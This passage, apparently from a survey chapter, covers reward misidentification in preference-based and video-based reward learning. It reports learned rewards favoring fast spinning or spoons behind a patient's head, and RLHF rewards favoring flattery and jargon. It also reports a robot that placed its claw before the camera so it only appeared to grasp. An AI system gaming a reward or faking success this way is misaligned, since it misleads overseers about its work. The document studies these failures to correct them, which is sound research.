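Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, consider a much wider range of possible goals. A vision-language model looks at one to three demonstrations and writes short programs that describe what the person might have intended, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then finds other ways to achieve each intention and scores how sensible the demonstrated way would have been. A detour counts as evidence of an intermediate goal only if a more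 direct plan would otherwise have been best. The vision-language model uses the scores to revise its programs. On tasks with new layouts and objects, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than that of systems in which a vision-language model plans without such scoring.

Habits remain a problem because the method treats an otherwise unlikely detail as evidence of an intention that would explain it. If someone keeps a mug upright when few efficient movements would have done so by chance, that is good evidence that she wanted it upright. But suppose she puts the kettle down with its handle to the left in all three demonstrations, and only one in 20 efficient movements would leave it that way. Each demonstration multiplies the odds that the handle's position is a requirement by about 20, so the three together multiply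 them by about 8,000. That figure is the same whether she wants the handle there or never thinks about it, as with the weight on the left hand in the earlier calculation.

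## Rewards that judge recorded behavior well and produce bad behavior

Comparing recordings can give a learner information that demonstrations leave out. A reward fitted to the tea demonstrations gives a large weight to the woman's use of her left hand. If she instead compares pairs of clips that differ only in which hand is used, and picks the left-handed clip about half the time, a reward fitted to her choices gives the hand a weight near zero. Comparisons can therefore separate a habit from a goal, but only if the clips differ in the habit. If she made all the clips herself, nearly all of them would be left-handed, and her choices would provide almost no evidence about the hand.

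### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method adds up the reward r over the steps of each clip and assumes that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the maximum entropy softmax with only two paths to choose from, and the learner again looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable. If clip A has a total reward of 3 and clip B has a total of 5, the model predicts that a person picks B 88 percent of the time. Researchers usually check the reward by measuring how often it ranks held-out pairs the same way the person did.

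Suppose the recorded cups hold between 100 and 240 milliliters of tea, and the woman prefers the fuller cup in every pair. A reward of one point per 10 milliliters then ranks every held-out pair correctly. But a policy can pour more than the recorded amounts, so one that optimizes this reward empties the 1.5-liter kettle and spills most of the tea on the counter. This earns 150 points, compared with 24 for the fullest recorded cup. Held-out accuracy is an average over recorded behavior, so it can miss mistakenly high rewards for other behavior, which optimization can find because it searches for the highest reward anywhere.

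### High accuracy and low success

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022, revised 2023), Tien, He and colleagues call this failure reward misidentification. The learned reward has a low test error, but a policy that optimizes it performs poorly under the true reward. They present their work as the first systematic study of the problem. It centers on three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

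For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on a known true reward. They recorded 324 runs, replacing anywhere from none to all of the expert's actions with random ones. Pairing every run with every other gave 52,326 pairs, but these contain no more variety than the 324 runs. In each pair, the researchers labeled the run with the higher true reward as better. They trained a neural network on these labels to learn a reward, then trained a new policy for a million steps to maximize that learned reward. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward.

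| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Learned reward's score for its own policy | Learned reward's score for the good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the learned reward scores the bad policy above the good one in all three tasks, so the optimizer did find behavior that the learned reward favors. If the learned reward were fine and only the optimization had failed, the good policy would score higher.

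The same check can also show that the learned reward is not at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded in 33 percent of runs with the largest dataset, compared with 86 percent for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward was higher for the good policy (816) than for the policy trained on it (191), so Tien and colleagues attribute the result to the optimization. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends on essentially one feature, forward speed, which probably makes it easy to learn.

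More comparisons helped unevenly. As the number of pairs increased from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 0.057 to 0.603 in Feeding but only from 0.000 to 0.013 in Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the largest dataset produced the highest test accuracy but by far the lowest true reward (−42.7, compared with −13.3 for the smallest).

The Reacher arm folds up and spins very fast. The learned reward correctly ranks a recorded run with a folded arm below a successful one, but it ranks the fast spin above both. High speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the weight is 0.05 points per unit of speed. Two recorded runs with speeds of 2 and 4 then differ by 0.1 points per step, which is too little to change most rankings. An arm spinning at a speed of 100 gets 5 points per step from its speed.

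### The spoon behind the head

In Feeding, nearly all recorded spoons approach the mouth from the front. The patient needs the absolute distance between spoon and mouth to be small, but the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and goes behind the head. The learned reward correctly ranks spilled food below a successful feeding, but it ranks a spoon behind the head above both.

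A learned reward can have this error and still score a high test accuracy. Let d be the spoon's final distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values behind it. The true reward is −|d| and the learned reward is −d, so they agree on any pair of runs that both end in front of the mouth. If 2 percent of runs end behind the mouth, the learned reward ranks at least 96 percent of pairs correctly. Both rewards are zero at the mouth, but 20 centimeters behind it the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20.

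Deleting irrelevant features doesn't remove the error, because the distance between spoon and mouth is a true cause of the reward. When Tien and colleagues deleted them, Feeding did not improve. De Haan and colleagues correct cloned policies by finding the right causes, but that would not help here either, because the network already had the right causes and had learned the wrong function of them. One could call this a failure to extrapolate instead of causal confusion, though the signed distance is also a correlate that stood in for the real cause. Either way, the learner needs comparisons in which some spoons go past the mouth.

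### What made the rewards worse

Deleting irrelevant features did help in Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. The input also contains joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates. Removing these distractors improved performance drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers put more of them back.

Errors in the labels also made the policies much worse, while test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues simulated raters who chose by the Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better run, who gave early steps less weight, who skipped pairs of poor runs, or who picked the wrong run 10 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry raters mislabeled only about 3 percent of pairs, and the reward trained on their labels was at least as accurate on the test as one trained on perfect labels.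 Some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5 percent led to worse behavior than rewards trained on less data with an accuracy of 98.5 percent.

The researchers used EPIC, which measures how much two reward functions differ over a chosen set of situations, to see where these rewards went wrong. In Feeding, over the situations in the training data, the reward from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one from perfect labels (0.136 against 0.165). Over the situations that the policies reached during practice, it was farther from the true reward (0.164 against 0.130), so an engineer who could compare them only on the training data would have chosen the wrong one.

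Hiding a cause of the preferences from the reward network had the largest effect. In Feeding, the success rate was 97.3 percent when the network could observe everything the preferences depended on, and 4.0 percent when it had no information about the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99 percent of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to carry out the task.

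The success rate of 0.973 is also much higher than the 0.603 in the table, although both come from Feeding with full information. Tien and colleagues do not explain the difference, but matching figures elsewhere in their results suggest that the better policy came from a larger reward network. If so, the larger network mostly fixed the spoon error, perhaps because it could fit the few random runs that took the spoon past the mouth.

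Larger networks did not reliably improve performance. Performance rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest dataset. In Reacher, it rose at first and then fell below that of the smallest network, and on the small datasets larger networks seemed to do worse. An EPIC comparison showed the same reversal as with noisy labels. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but farther from it in the situations that practice led to (0.707 against 0.598).

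In the Itch Scratching task, the researchers tried more data, larger networks, perfect labels, no distractors and full information, but the policy still could not scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since its last contact and does not press too hard. The network's inputs included all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but the network didn't combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that showed directly whether a scratch had occurred.

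### Two remedies that did not work

Because the trouble may start when a policy leaves the training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the policy for leaving. They trained a classifier to distinguish situations in the training data from those that a policy reaches, and subtracted a penalty based on the classifier's output from the learned reward. They tried four penalty weights from 0.01 to 10, and performance got worse. The policy apparently found behavior that fooled the classifier too. They had trained the classifier in advance and did not update it during practice, so, like the reward, it was reliable only near the data it had learned from. The result counts against this version of the penalty, but Tien and colleagues expect that other versions could succeed.

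Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons during practice. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten runs from the latest policy, labeled comparisons among these runs and between them and the old ones, and trained the reward and the policy a little further. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This is surprising because the new labels covered exactly the behavior that the reward had overrated. They call the experiment preliminary, and using more new runs per round, or choosing them better, might still help.

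A reward learned together with a policy may be wrong even when the two end up working well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned rewards to train new policies from scratch and found that this could fail. A new policy makes different mistakes during training, and the reward may never have been trained on labels for them.

### Still water in a grid world

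*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a small benchmark of six grid tasks for studying the problem with fewer resources. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal cell while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stands still. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success. If the learned reward gives credit for calm water, the agent will also earn reward by stopping anywhere else. In the other three tasks, the goal usually has a particular position or color during training. For example, the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow in training but can be any color in the test.

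The IMPEC method chooses which runs a person should judge and ranks them from best to worst. It keeps many reward networks that fit the labels so far, and picks the run whose place in the ranking would narrow them down the most. The person then compares this run with a few ranked runs until its place is clear. In a ranking of 30 runs, this takes about five comparisons, and the new run's place then implies how it compares with all 30.

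With the same number of questions to the person, IMPEC had a higher average return than the standard method in all six tasks. In the task with a strip of lava in the agent's way, IMPEC averaged 17.7 and the standard method averaged 8.7. Most of the gap came from runs in which the standard method learned a reward for entirely the wrong goal, which also made its results vary far more (a standard deviation of 12.8, against 2.0 for IMPEC).

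The evidence is modest, because each average comes from only five runs and the difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only one task. In a separate test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). Chen and colleagues tested IMPEC only with fairly clean labels, and a wrong label could do more damage than usual because IMPEC derives many other comparisons from it.

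In the lava task, the standard method became as consistent as IMPEC when given 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times IMPEC's data, but they count only the 150 pairs that IMPEC starts with. IMPEC also needs a person to answer 150 questions to sort the runs, so the standard method takes five times the human effort.

The cue and the goal can also coincide in every comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated robot that should handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always has the same color. For picking up a cube, the standard reward ranked 98 percent of test pairs correctly, but only 54 percent after the colors were swapped. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83 to 17 percent. The size of the drop varied a lot, and accuracy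 for pushing a cube without image input stayed at 99 percent.

Hwang and colleagues' baseline methods barely improved when the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000. Their own method adds a reason to each choice, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the reward so that features matching the reason account for the choice. With 2,000 comparisons, its accuracy for picking up a cube after the color change was 91 percent. A program supplied the choices and the reasons, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles the vague or mistaken reasons that people may give.

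### Human raters and language models

Most of the work above uses simulated raters that judge by a known true reward. Human raters can also have biases, and the best evidence about these comes from language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to maximize a reward learned from people's choices between answers. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* describes long answers, an agreeable tone and flattery as shortcuts that such rewards learn.

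In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this by rewriting answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. The models they tested included four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three commercial language models acting as judges. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. On average, the added features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model and −0.12 with those of the human judges.

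In the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had jargon, people chose it 54.4 percent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, this slight preference corresponds to a weight of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18. But a reward with that weight scores the answer with jargon higher in every pair that is otherwise equal, so a policy that optimizes it adds jargon wherever doing so doesn't lower the rest of the reward. The four reward models disagreed with the human majority on jargon more than half of the time.

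Lists are different because the new human judges liked them too. The raters in the training data chose lists 65.5 percent of the time and the reward models strongly favored them, so disagreement was only about 15 percent. Removing the preference for lists would make the reward worse by the judges' standards.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that more data from the same source cannot remove the weights on irrelevant features. They analyze direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. In a linear approximation, they show that an irrelevant feature generally receives some weight if preferred answers have more of it on average, or if it correlates with a relevant feature.

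Their equations have an important exception. Suppose quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and that winners lead by 0.5 in quality on average. If raters respond only to quality, winners also lead by 0.4 in length. Up to a common scale, the weights then satisfy

w(quality) + 0.8 · w(length) = 0.5

0.8 · w(quality) + w(length) = 0.4

The solution gives quality a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of zero, so correlation alone does not make the model reward length. But if winners also lead by 0.5 in length, both weights are 0.28. Length can gain weight because raters slightly prefer long answers, or because the model measures quality imperfectly and length supplies some of the missing information, as the brake light did for the faulty pedestrian detector.

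In the language-model test of Moya and colleagues, price, distance and rating determined which of two hotels was better, while features such as lobby size only correlated with quality. Accuracy was 92 percent under training conditions, 74 percent without the correlation and 64 percent with the correlation reversed. Adding pairs of about equally good hotels that differed in the irrelevant features, with the winner chosen at random, raised accuracy under the reversed correlation to 87 percent without lowering it under training conditions. The preferences were synthetic, and the researchers knew which features to vary. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by Moya, Matlia and colleagues, achieves similar improvements with fewer such pairs by choosing those for which the trained model wrongly predicts a strong preference.

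Held-out accuracy remains a common way to compare reward models for language. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that measures it, concludes that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy often predicts the final model's performance poorly. It proposes versions of the measure that give more weight to harmful ranking errors. These usually predict performance better, but they can still be weak predictors.

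RLHF can produce a poor model even when the reward ranks answers correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave them nearly equal scores produced a worse language model than less accurate rewards did, because the small differences in score gave the optimizer only a weak signal. The check that Tien and colleagues used can distinguish this problem from a misidentified reward, because only a misidentified reward scores the answers of the poor model it trained above those of a good model.

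## Camera-visible cues in rewards learned from video

Rewards for text can come to favor irrelevant features such as length and jargon. In a video of someone making tea, the irrelevant features include the tiles, the light and the person's hands. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many ways to turn such videos into a reward. Many of these methods train a network to tell success from failure, to measure how close an image is to a demonstration, or to estimate how far along the task is. The network can often do well at any of these in training without detecting the features that matter.

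A network that classifies success needs examples of failure. If every success comes from the woman's kitchen and every failure from a robot laboratory, the network can separate the two groups perfectly by the blue tiles, without using any information about the tea.

A reward can also compare the current image with a picture of the finished task. Zhang and colleagues warn that such goal images are sensitive to viewpoint, object appearance, scene layout and the differences between human and robot bodies. For example, the last frame of a tea-making video may show a hand beside the cup, which a robot's gripper will not match. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would also give more weight to things that take up more of the image. If a robot arm covered 600 pixels of a 64-by-64-pixel image and the folded corner of a cloth covered 60, the arm would get ten times as much weight.

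Rewards based on learned image features can fail in a similar way to those based on pixels, though they are less crude. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, Verghese and Atkeson (2026) used VIP, a reward that measures a learned distance to a goal image, to train a real robot to fold a cloth. The goal image showed the gripper above the two stacked corners. In one run, the robot learned to ignore the cloth, move its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there.

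### Any difference between two recordings

Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish video frames of the expert from frames of the learner's own attempts, without labels for success or failure. The discriminator learns to output a number D near 1 for the expert's frames and near 0 for the learner's. The learner receives a reward of −log(1 − D) for each frame, so the reward is highest for frames that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. After the learner has practiced for a while, the discriminator trains on its new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

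Suppose the final frame shows a hot cup in 98 percent of the woman's clips but in only 10 percent of the robot's. A discriminator that uses only the cup should output 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.10), or 0.91, when there is a cup, and 0.02 when there isn't. The corresponding rewards, 2.38 and 0.02, give the robot useful guidance. Once the robot also succeeds 98 percent of the time, the output is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 with or without a cup. The tiles still distinguish the robot's frames from the woman's, so a discriminator that uses them outputs nearly 0 for every robot frame. The reward is then close to zero whatever the robot does, and the robot can even lose the skill it had.

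In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) described this process and called it causal confusion in the discriminator. They used simulated robot arms and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block and scored a point for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200. Standard adversarial imitation, improved by changing when episodes end, reached about 165 in the first 12 hours of training. When the researchers added an irrelevant blue block and green block, the same method reached about 30.

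The discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Its output approached 1 for these demonstrations but fell below 0.5 for 25 new ones by human operators, so it classified the new demonstrations as the robot's. In another version, the researchers started the robot's practice episodes with block positions copied from the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use the positions to identify the robot. The robot then did much better. This is good evidence that the block positions caused the failure, because the researchers changed them directly.

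The extra blocks and a change in the color of the expert's gripper both hurt adversarial imitation but hardly affected behavioral cloning. A cloned policy learns only from the expert's recordings, whereas the discriminator in adversarial imitation learns from the differences between the expert's recordings and the robot's, which nearly always differ in some irrelevant way.

The remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode. Neither the expert nor the robot has done anything useful by then, so any difference between their early frames is probably irrelevant to the task. If the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them to make it unlearn the difference. TRAIL also ends practice episodes when the robot seems to be succeeding, because otherwise the discriminator would learn to treat a lifted block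 as a sign of the robot. With the extra blocks, TRAIL reached about 180, but only about 10 without random changes to the brightness, cropping and rotation of the images.

This remedy would not work on a habit. The woman's use of her left hand does not show in the first ten frames, when she has not yet touched the kettle, so the discriminator can still use it to recognize her and would then reward the robot for using its left gripper. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that irrelevant features can draw a policy into situations with no meaningful behavior. It penalizes features whose link to the expert changes between parts of the data, but this penalty would also miss a habit that the expert shows in every recording.

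### The claw in front of the object

People who judge video can make mistakes even when no discriminator is involved. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects, with a reward based on people's choices between pairs of short clips. The robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

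A single image gives little information about depth. If a claw is 40 centimeters from the camera and an object is 80 centimeters away on the same line, the two overlap in the picture. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, stress that the judges had only one viewpoint. In comparisons, the judges preferred clips with the claw in front of the object, so training made that position more common. This could happen without the robot having any notion of deceiving them.

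The learned reward may have predicted the judges' choices perfectly. The system kept collecting choices as the robot's behavior changed, but more choices of the same kind would not have helped because the new labels repeated the mistake. In the experiments of Tien and colleagues, the new comparisons were labeled correctly.

OpenAI solved the problem without changing the learning method by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the judges to estimate depth. A second camera at the side would probably have worked too. Neither the lines nor a second camera would reveal a grip that touches the object but is too weak to lift it, unless the clip also showed the robot trying to lift.

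### Elapsed time as progress

A frame's position in a recording can serve as a progress label without human labeling. If a clip has 300 frames and ends in success, frame 150 can count as 50 percent done. These labels are roughly right when people work steadily. But when every clip ends in success, later frames in a clip always get higher labels, so anything that changes steadily with time predicts the labels as well as progress on the task does. In the tea recordings, this could be the fog spreading on the window or the sunlight moving across the tiles.

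The labels also go wrong when people pause. Suppose the woman takes five minutes to make tea, and halfway through she spends another five minutes on the phone. In the ten-minute recording, the frame just before the call is labeled 25 percent and the frame just after it 75 percent, so half of the recorded progress happens while she is on the phone. Verghese and Atkeson make this objection to rewards based on time. Interruptions and hesitation are common in everyday video, and they lower the label of every frame before them.

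Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, a method first released in 2025, train a network on pairs of frames instead. For frames u and v of a clip with T frames, the network predicts

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

which is positive if v comes later and negative if it comes earlier. The training includes pairs in both orders, so the network also learns what undoing the task looks like. It trains mostly on frames that are close together, because the robot's reward at each step is the predicted distance from one frame to the next. The robot also receives a signal from the simulator when it succeeds.

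Liu and colleagues tested a method that learns rewards from video on ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 successful videos for each. It had the highest final success rate and learned fastest in nine of the ten, and it also outperformed the simulator's hand-written reward in nine. When they left out the reversed pairs, performance dropped sharply in two tasks where failed grasps are common, because the learned reward counted failed grasps as partial success.

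Reversed pairs don't remove a cue that changes steadily over time, however. Fog that spreads when the clip runs forward shrinks when it runs backward, so it predicts the sign of d in both directions. The step rewards over a whole clip add up to about 1. A robot that stands idle while the window fogs over could therefore collect about as much progress reward as one that makes tea, and only the separate success signal would distinguish them. A reversed success also looks different from most real failures. In a reversed video of pouring, the tea rises from the cup into the spout, while a robot that fails is more likely to miss the cup.

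Liu and colleagues tested *TimeRewarder* partly by checking how well its estimated progress follows the order of frames in 100 new successful videos, with +1 for a perfect match. It scored best, but a program that only counted frames would score +1 on every video, including failures. Their comparison of two successful attempts with two failed ones is more informative, though it is small. In one failure, the robot made the motion of opening a window in midair without touching the handle. Two of the rival methods counted this as progress because it resembled the real motion, while the estimate from *TimeRewarder* rose only when the robot made contact.

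Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method has trouble with back-and-forth movements. In their example, a hand reaches toward a drawer four steps before the end of the task and withdraws one step before the end, and the two images look the same. A network given only one image estimates 2.5 remaining steps for both. The next correct step after reaching out is three steps from the end, so the estimate would rise and the robot would lose half a step of reward for making it. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several past frames. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) treats the same problem as unsolved even for familiar procedures, since mistakes can also interrupt or reverse progress.

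### Taking the clock away

A network that receives 20 video frames in order can estimate progress by counting them, outputting 5, 10, 15 percent and so on without using the images. *RynnValue* (2026) counters this by sampling frames at irregular intervals, shuffling them, and preventing the network from using its estimates for other frames when it makes a new one. Without the last measure, the network could extend a smooth curve from its other estimates and miss a setback such as a dropped cup.

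An earlier method, GVL, gives shuffled video frames to a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, and asks it to estimate the progress in each frame. *TOPReward* (2026) reports that GVL works much better with Google's Gemini than with open models, and attributes this to the difficulty of writing well-formed numbers for every frame, a separate skill from understanding video. Liu and colleagues tried a version of their own method that puts shuffled frames back in order, and it did worse than predicting the distance between two frames.

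Shuffling a video's frames removes only the information in their position. If a window fogs over while someone makes tea, the fog is still visible in the images, so a network can use it to put the frames back in order. The network needs clips in which the window fogs over but no one makes tea to learn that fog doesn't indicate progress.

### Adding failures to the training data

Large collections of robot video contain few failures, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made some from successful clips. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a clip of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful clips short. Scores run from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. Because the same scene appears with both high and low scores, the background alone can't predict the score. They also added real attempts,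 good and bad, that people had scored.

Trained on all of this data, their smaller model had an average error of 0.845 points on a test that included failures. Without the altered instructions and shortened clips, the error was 1.450. But the improvement appeared only on the part of the test that Lee and colleagues had built with the same two techniques. On real robot attempts, the error was 0.806 with these artificial failures and 0.797 without them. Shortened clips may also teach the model to give short clips low scores, which would help only on other shortened clips.

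The RoboReward experiments on real robots provide stronger evidence. A robot trained on two tasks in settings absent from the reward model's training data, with 20 test attempts each. The larger RoboReward model raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5 to 50 percent and at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 percent. On the same tasks, success reached 75 and 90 percent when a person gave the rewards, and 10 and 45 percent with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model available at the time.

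Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate rewards produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. In contrast, Tien and colleagues' accurate rewards still produced bad behavior. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues compared rewards of very different quality, including an untrained one, and started their robots from a policy already trained on demonstrations. Accuracy may still distinguish a poor reward from a decent one.

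Other recent methods use real failures in training. *ViVa* (2026) labels each frame with the fraction of the clip that remains, and adds 1 if the attempt fails. A frame halfway through a clip is labeled 0.5 if the attempt succeeds and 1.5 if it fails. Frames from before the mistake get the higher label too, so a network could learn to predict failure from the lighting on a day when many attempts failed. *Event2Reward* (2026) uses time labels only for successes and learns from relations between moments in both successful and failed attempts.

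In *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025) let a robot practice with an early version of the reward, then add its imperfect attempts to the training data. They also use this early version to find where each attempt failed, by checking whether the images still match the description of the current step. This saves human labor, but if the early version relies on the tiles, the new labels may repeat that error.

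The tests differ as much as the methods. Lee and colleagues note that OpenGVL, a public ranking of models that estimate progress, uses only successful demonstrations, so it can't detect a model that only tracks elapsed time. *Robometer* (2026), which learns partly from comparisons between attempts, includes dropped objects, spills, stalled robots and robots that carry out the wrong instruction. Its estimates fall sharply after the robot drops an object and stay low when the robot smoothly does the wrong thing. The RoboReward test covers 14 types of robot and many scenes. The best model on it had an error of 0.665 overall but 1.394 on one two-armed robot. Because the robot, task and camera all change together, this gap doesn't show which of them the model relied on.

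### Rewarding the movement of objects

Verghese and Atkeson try to leave the person out of the reward. They track points on the relevant objects in videos that people recorded with head-mounted and similar cameras during everyday tasks, and train a network to predict where each point will move next. When the robot acts, the reward for each point is the cosine of the angle between its predicted and actual movement, or zero if the cosine is negative. If a microwave door moves in the predicted direction, the reward is 1 per point. The reward falls to 0.5 if the door moves at 60 degrees to the prediction, and to zero if it doesn't move.

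Each robot started with a policy cloned from ten demonstrations and then made 100 practice attempts, which took about an hour. The table gives the average success rate over three runs.

| Task | Cloned policy | After practice with VIP | After practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

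Practice with VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one failed attempt, the robot missed the microwave's handle but still pulled back as if holding it. VIP gave this attempt some reward, while the motion reward gave it none because the door never moved. The comparison somewhat favors the motion reward, since VIP is a general model and the motion network was trained on videos of the specific task. In a simulated cabinet task with far more practice, the two did about equally well.

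The motion reward could also have a loophole because it doesn't penalize movement in the wrong direction. By the formula alone, a policy could earn up to 50 per point by rocking a door for 100 steps, compared with 30 for opening it once in 30 steps. With a reward based on changes in estimated progress, as in *TimeRewarder*, the rewards for forward and backward steps would roughly cancel. Verghese and Atkeson limited how far practice could change the cloned policy, which makes such behavior less likely.

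They describe the predicted movements as the demonstrators' preferences. This is partly right for the woman's kettle. The reward depends on how the kettle moves, not on which hand moves it, so using the left hand earns no reward in itself. But if the people in the videos usually put the kettle down with its handle to the left, the network will predict that the kettle turns that way, and the robot will earn reward for copying the turn.

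## Interventions and targeted queries

If a robot earns reward for turning the kettle's handle to the left, more videos from the same people won't stop it from doing so. To find out whether the turn matters, someone has to change the situation and observe the result, or ask the demonstrators. De Haan and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm for cloned policies. The algorithm identifies which inputs influence the demonstrator's actions, but this doesn't establish what she wants.

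### One network for every subset of inputs

Suppose a policy for pouring tea has three inputs: whether the water is boiling, whether the window is fogged, and whether the radio is on. Each input either influences the woman's decision to pour or doesn't, so there are 2³ = 8 possible sets of causes, and with n inputs there are 2ⁿ. Training a separate policy for each set soon becomes impossible. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network that can act as any of them:

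π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

X is the list of inputs, and G is a list of ones and zeros that marks a subset of them. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, which sets every input outside the subset to zero. The network also receives G itself, because otherwise a zero in the window's entry could mean either that the window is clear or that G hides its state. If the water is boiling, the window is fogged and the radio is off, X is (1, 1, 0). With G = (1, 0, 1), the network receives (1, 0, 0) followed by (1, 0, 1). Each training example comes with a randomly drawn G, and the network learns to predict the woman's action from the inputs that G leaves visible.

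Suppose that in half of the recorded moments the water is boiling, the window is fogged, and she pours. In the other half, the water is cool, the window is clear, and she waits. A policy given only the water matches every recorded action, and so does one given only the fog. A policy given neither has to guess. A policy given both also matches the recordings, but they don't determine what it does when the water is boiling and the window is clear, or when the water is cool and the window is fogged. Assume that it pours half of the time in those cases. Giving any of these policies the radio as well makes no difference.

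### Asking where the policies disagree

In the expert-query version, the robot first collects situations by acting with a mixture of all the policies. The algorithm then scores each situation by how far the individual policies' predictions are from the mixture's, using the KL measure. When the water is boiling and the window is fogged, the policy that uses neither cue pours with probability 0.5 and the others always pour, which gives a score of 0.20. When the water is boiling but an open window has cleared the glass, the water policy pours with probability 1, the fog policy with probability 0 and the rest with probability 0.5. The score rises to 0.35, so the algorithm queries the woman about this situation. It also queries her about a cold morning when the window is fogged and the water is cool.

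She says she would pour in the first case and wait in the second. The water policy gets both right, the fog policy gets both wrong, and the others get half right on average. With eight subsets, an engineer could compare them all. For larger problems, the algorithm gives each input a weight. It scores a sample of subsets, fits a linear regression that predicts the score from the inputs each subset includes, and draws high-scoring combinations more often in the next round. De Haan and colleagues score subsets by their prediction loss, but this example uses the share of correct answers. The regression gives the water +0.5, the fog −0.5 and the radio zero, so the best subset includes the water and excludes the fog. Whether the radio stays would depend on noise, and keeping it is harmless if the network has learned to ignore it.

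### Comparing returns

When no expert is available, the algorithm can run the policies. It draws a subset, runs the corresponding policy for a whole episode, and records the return, or total reward. The regression then works as before.

Suppose the robot always makes tea when its policy receives only the water as input, and never when it receives neither the water nor the fog. With only the fog it succeeds on 50 percent of runs, and with both on 75 percent. If the algorithm samples all subsets equally often, the water gets a weight of 0.625 and the fog gets 0.125. The fog's weight is positive because, without the water, adding the fog raises the success rate from 0 to 50 percent. A search that stopped here would keep the fog. But the larger weight on the water makes the algorithm draw subsets with the water more often, and in those the fog lowers the success rate from 100 to 75 percent. Once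 more than two thirds of the runs include the water, the fog's weight turns negative.

### Results on the five tasks

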